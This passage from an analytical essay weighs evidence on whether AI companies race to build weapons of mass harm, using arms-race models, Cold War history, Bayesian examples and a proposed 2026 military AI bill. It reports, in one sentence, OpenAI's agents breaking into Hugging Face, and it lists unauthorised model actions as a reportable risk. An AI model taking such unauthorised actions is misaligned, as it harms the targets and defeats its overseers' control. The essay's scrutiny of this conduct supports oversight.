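Richardson tested his model on the military spending from 1908 to 1914 of the two alliances that fought the First World War. For AI companies, x and y could be the computing power used in their largest training runs, their research budgets or their models' scores on a hacking test. But the same chips can train a model to do accounts or to design a toxin, so none of these figures measures weapons development specifically. Revenue from military contracts is a closer measure, although those contracts also cover office software. The best measure would be the staff and computing time that each company devotes to weapons, but the companies don't publish either.

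Fatigue also fits companies badly. A country that keeps building battleships eventually runs short of money because they earn nothing, but a better AI model brings in customers, whose payments help finance the next one. Suppose a company has no rival, so k is 0, and each unit of computing power earns enough each year to buy another fifth of a unit. Then a is −0.2, and if g is still 1, the company grows by 1 + 0.2x a year. This is the same growth as in the runaway column of the table, even though the company isn't racing anyone.

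Two companies can therefore both grow explosively for purely internal reasons. Smith points out that they can also do so because both are responding to something else. That might be a shared enemy for countries, or cheaper chips or eager investors for AI companies.

Researchers have had trouble finding Richardson's pattern even among countries. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries or alliances commonly described as being in arms races, and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was statistically independent. India and Pakistan looked like a better example from 1962 to 1997, but Smith reports that the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. He also warns that there are so many measures and time periods to choose from that researchers can keep searching until one confirms what they already believed. AI companies have published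 only a few years of patchy figures, so fitting the equations to them would probably reveal very little.

The model is more useful as a guide to what to look for, which is k, the strength of one side's reaction to the other's arms. Before 1914, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Historians can identify a written rule like this, which ties one side's arms to the others', without statistics. The closest known equivalents at AI companies are the clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor does. These clauses show that companies plan their reactions to one another. Because those reactions concern safety measures, the clauses are evidence of a race, but not of a race for weapons.

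### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and many Americans concluded that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that Soviet industry could put 100 intercontinental missiles into service during 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by saying that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap".

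Better evidence was available before Kennedy won the election. In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers who had looked for the Soviet launch sites themselves concluded that only one, at Tyuratam, was working. The official estimate at the time was that 35 missiles would be on launchers by the middle of that year. In an essay on the dispute, the CIA (1975) attributed it to a huge gap in information, which agents, intercepted signals and photographs closed in late 1961. By then satellite pictures showed about 10 Soviet missiles, against 57 American ones.

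The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) gives the revised assessment. It acknowledges that significant gaps remained but says the assessment was on firmer ground than ever before. The earlier assessment had been wrong about the size of the Soviet missile programme, but the programme was real. The Soviet Union attempted 39 launches from Tyuratam between January and mid-September 1961, many of which failed.

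A count of existing weapons, or at least launchers, should come before any estimate of what somebody could build. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians talked as though the missiles existed. Much of the case against AI developers likewise starts from what a model could help someone do. Boasts are also poor evidence of a weapon. Khrushchev gained from looking stronger than he was, and so does a company selling AI.

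A slightly earlier scare, over Soviet bombers, involved a different mistake. In 1956 an American spy plane photographed an airbase that held nearly the whole bomber fleet. Analysts assumed that other bases were just as full and multiplied the count, so their estimate of the fleet was far too high. Someone who reads one alarming military contract and assumes that the secret ones are all like it is extrapolating in the same way.

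### The fear of a German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was already interested. Many scientists, including several refugees from the Nazis, later joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

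Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided against an all-out effort to build a weapon. Its physicists were still trying to get a reactor to work when the war ended. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project around the end of that year because he no longer saw a reason for it, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test followed in July, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

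A real weapons programme can grow out of a reaction to a rival that is barely trying. Evidence that China isn't racing to build superintelligence is therefore weak evidence that American companies aren't. Observers can learn more from how a programme behaves once its people find out that the rival is far behind. If they were only reacting to the rival, they should slow down. The Manhattan Project didn't, because by then the army had an almost complete weapon and wanted to use it to finish the war. In Richardson's terms, the programme was now driven less by k, the reaction to a rival's arms, than by g, the motives that don't depend on them.

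If an AI company says it has to hurry because of a competitor, one test is whether it slows down when the competitor stumbles. If it keeps up its pace, the competitor was probably not its main reason for hurrying. That wouldn't show that it was building a weapon, since it might just want the sales.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines, and did make some, but its institutes secretly worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

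In 1979 anthrax escaped from a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments didn't believe this, but had no proof of how large the weapons effort was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. American and British inspectors visited several sites in January 1991, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

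Biopreparat hid its purpose for about 15 years, so a lack of public evidence can't clear anyone by itself. An outsider judging it by its published research would have seen a somewhat secretive drug company. Its production and testing set it apart, because a vaccine maker has no use for tonnes of dried anthrax or a chamber for testing how germs spread after an explosion.

A commercial AI developer would probably find such a secret harder to keep. Unlike Soviet scientists, its researchers can resign and give interviews, and several researchers at AI companies have done so to accuse their former employers of recklessness. Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner both left over concerns about mass death or military use, and neither is known to have described a hidden project to build a weapon of mass harm. This counts in the companies' favour, but it covers only what ordinary staff can see. An engineer with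 a security clearance could go to prison for talking about a classified project.

### Signs that would separate the two cases

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies would look much the same whether or not the companies were racing to build weapons of mass harm. The table compares such a race with ordinary dual-use work, which may include conventional military work.

| Sign | In a race for weapons of mass harm | In ordinary dual-use work |
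|---|---|---|
| Dedicated budgets and staff | A team with its own money whose success depends on a working weapon | Teams that sell to governments, test for dangers or build safeguards |
| Training data with no peaceful use | Results of weapons trials, such as how far a cloud of nerve agent spreads and how many people it would kill | Virology, chemistry and software flaws, which doctors and defenders also study |
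| Work on delivery or production | Designs for sprayers or warheads, or for making an agent by the tonne | None, or a small sample of something harmless for a laboratory test |
| Tests of lethality | Testers look for the deadliest result, and designers build on it | Testers look for dangerous answers, and the company blocks them |
| Removal of safeguards for one customer | The model stops refusing to help with mass killing, because the customer wants that help | The model stops refusing requests that the customer's lawful work requires, and keeps its other limits |
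| Secrecy beyond trade secrets | The company hides the project's existence from its own safety staff and from lawmakers with a right to know | The company protects its methods, customers' data and unrepaired flaws, but lets cleared outsiders look |
| Changes of plan after a rival's move | Weapons work gets more money or fewer checks soon after a rival's weapon comes to light | A product comes out earlier, or costs less, after a rival's launch |

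Work on delivery or production would be the strongest of these signs, because general training doesn't require it. A model can learn about viruses without its developer intending it to, but a company would have to decide to build a factory for drying them. The removal of safeguards is much more ambiguous. OpenAI trained some of its models to write exploits and refuse less because network defenders had asked for this, so an observer has to know which refusals the developer removed.

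Secrecy is weak evidence of a weapons race because organizations also keep ordinary work secret. A bank protects its customers' records, for example, and an army may keep its purchase of translation software secret. Hiding a project from people entitled to see it, such as the company's own board or a cleared inspector, would be stronger evidence.

Only the last sign bears directly on racing. A company with no competitors could have a weapons programme that shows the first six. For the last sign, one plan dated before the rival's announcement and another dated after it would be much better evidence than two launch dates.

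### How much a piece of evidence is worth

It helps to ask how likely a piece of evidence would be if the accusation were false, as well as if it were true. The figures that follow are made up to show the method.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI companies are secretly racing to build a weapon of mass harm. Suppose also that 90% of the racing companies sign a military contract, but so do 60% of the others, since armed forces also buy software for payrolls and spare parts. Then 90 racing companies and 540 others have contracts. Learning that a company has a contract therefore raises the probability that it is racing from 10% to 90 in 630, or about 14%.

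Now suppose the company withdraws from a weapons contest. Perhaps 10% of the racing companies with contracts would do that, and 30% of the innocent ones. This leaves 9 racers and 162 others, so the chance that the company is racing falls to 9 in 171, or about 5%.

The contract changed the estimate only a little because it was common in both groups. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. That ratio is 0.9 to 0.6 for the contract, which multiplies the odds by one and a half, and 0.1 to 0.3 for the withdrawal, which divides them by three.

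The same method shows why some kinds of evidence deserve far more attention than others. Each row below starts again from the 5%.

| What an observer learns next | Likelihood if the company is racing | Likelihood if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insider reports a weapons project, and staff are free to talk | 0.4 | 0.98 | 2% |
| No insider reports a weapons project, but staff would go to prison for talking | 0.95 | 0.98 | 5% |
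| Inspectors confirm tests meant to make a weapon deadlier | 0.3 | 0.003 | 85% |

A lack of reports from insiders is weak evidence against a race if they are free to speak, and almost no evidence if they are not, as the secret Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat showed. One confirmed test of lethality would be stronger evidence of a race than many ordinary contracts.

An easy mistake in this arithmetic is to count the same evidence twice. Three newspaper reports of one contract are one piece of evidence, so together they should raise the original 10% only to about 14%. Someone who treated them as three separate findings would multiply the odds by one and a half three times and get about 27%. Sources can also overlap less obviously, since many articles about military AI rely on the same released records or the same unnamed official.

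People will also disagree about the likelihoods. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest looks like evidence of restraint, but a suspicious critic might think a company with a secret programme would be just as likely to withdraw from a public one. If the two likelihoods are equal, the withdrawal doesn't change the critic's estimate. The result also depends on the starting probability. The same two pieces of evidence would take one person from 50% to about 33% and another from 1% to about 0.5%. The method can't settle such an argument, but it shows whether two people disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand.

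### The records that outsiders can't see

Many of the signs in the table would show up in contracts, but the public record of American contracts is poor. The Defense Department buys much of its AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside ordinary federal purchasing rules. Poulson reports that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending. The 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were agreements of this type, so their absence from the site would not be evidence that they didn't exist.

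Another database, the Federal Procurement Data System, used to fill much of this gap. Poulson calls it the main public source on more than $100 billion of military AI contracts. In late February 2026, its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, which requires an account and limits how fast software can collect records. He found that the old system's data feed still worked, but people would have to know it existed to use it.

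Some entries in official databases are false. A security researcher inserted two fake $1 payments to OpenAI into them to show that it was possible, and told the government what he had done. Several years earlier, Poulson had found a supposed $1 billion payment from Palantir to itself, with a description that mentioned a homeless shelter. So an alarming entry needs checking against a second record.

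Contracts also reveal less than people expect, because ceilings like the one on OpenAI's 2025 award make them look larger than they are, and the government has blacked out many of the important passages. Members of Congress have had to ask for basic facts. In her July letter, Warren asked whether talks with any other AI company had failed, and why. An answer could show that a company turned the work down, which would be evidence of restraint that outsiders have not seen. She also asked how the department picks a model for a particular job and compares the accuracy of different companies' models. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

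The companies hold the rest of the evidence, including their training data, what their military models will do that their public models won't, and what their managers wrote to one another after a competitor's launch. Anthropic's stock market listing requires it to publish regular accounts, but these mainly cover sums that matter to investors. A contract worth 0.2 percent of its revenue may never have to be listed separately, whatever its purpose.

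### What disclosure, audits and a new law would open

Companies could publish much of this evidence without giving away trade secrets or helping anyone copy a model. OpenAI could start with the share of Astra's training that involved attacking software. Every developer could publish its total military revenue and list the kinds of request that its military models accept but its public models refuse.

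Auditors could find out more, because they can read secret material and publish only their conclusions. They could check that the published share was accurate, or compare a company's plans from before and after a rival's move. The White House accord promises outside auditors, but a company with something to hide would have good reason to choose a narrow audit. The auditors would also need security clearances to examine the military models, so the department would have to cooperate.

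The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would require frontier developers that supply the department to tell it within 72 hours if someone stole a model, tampered with its training data or tried to infiltrate the company for a foreign adversary. They would have seven days to report serious flaws and worrying behaviour that they had not already disclosed, including unauthorised actions by a model, a marked improvement at cyber-attack, and abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and a company in OpenAI's position would probably have had to report the break-in within a week of discovering it.

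These reports would show what models can do and how they fail, but they would contain little evidence of a company's purpose and none of whether it was reacting to a competitor. They would also go first to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who has spent much of the year trying to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. A company might be nervous about sending him a list of its model's faults that he could use against it in the next negotiation, but a vague report would not satisfy anyone.

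The bill would give the department seven days to report an incident to the armed services committees in Congress. The department would also have to notify those committees 15 days before first using AI for a new category of high-risk work, such as targeting or cyber-attack, and describe the mission, the tests and the safeguards. In extraordinary circumstances it could notify them up to 48 hours after the first use. The bill would also ban the department from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them, which would close the gap that "all lawful purposes" leaves open.

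Very little of this would reach the public directly. The bill requires the department to protect classified information and trade secrets, and it doesn't make anyone publish the reports. Committee members could judge the accusation much better than outsiders, who would have to rely on what those members chose to say.

The public would learn most about autonomous weapons. The bill would ban them, with exceptions mainly for defensive systems that a person supervises, and the department would need Congress to pass a resolution before fielding any other kind. The bill requires the resolution to name the system and its mission, but the wording it prescribes identifies the weapon only by the date of the department's request, and the details of that request would be in a classified annex. Unless Congress fixes this contradiction, the public might learn that lawmakers had approved an autonomous weapon,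 but not what it was.
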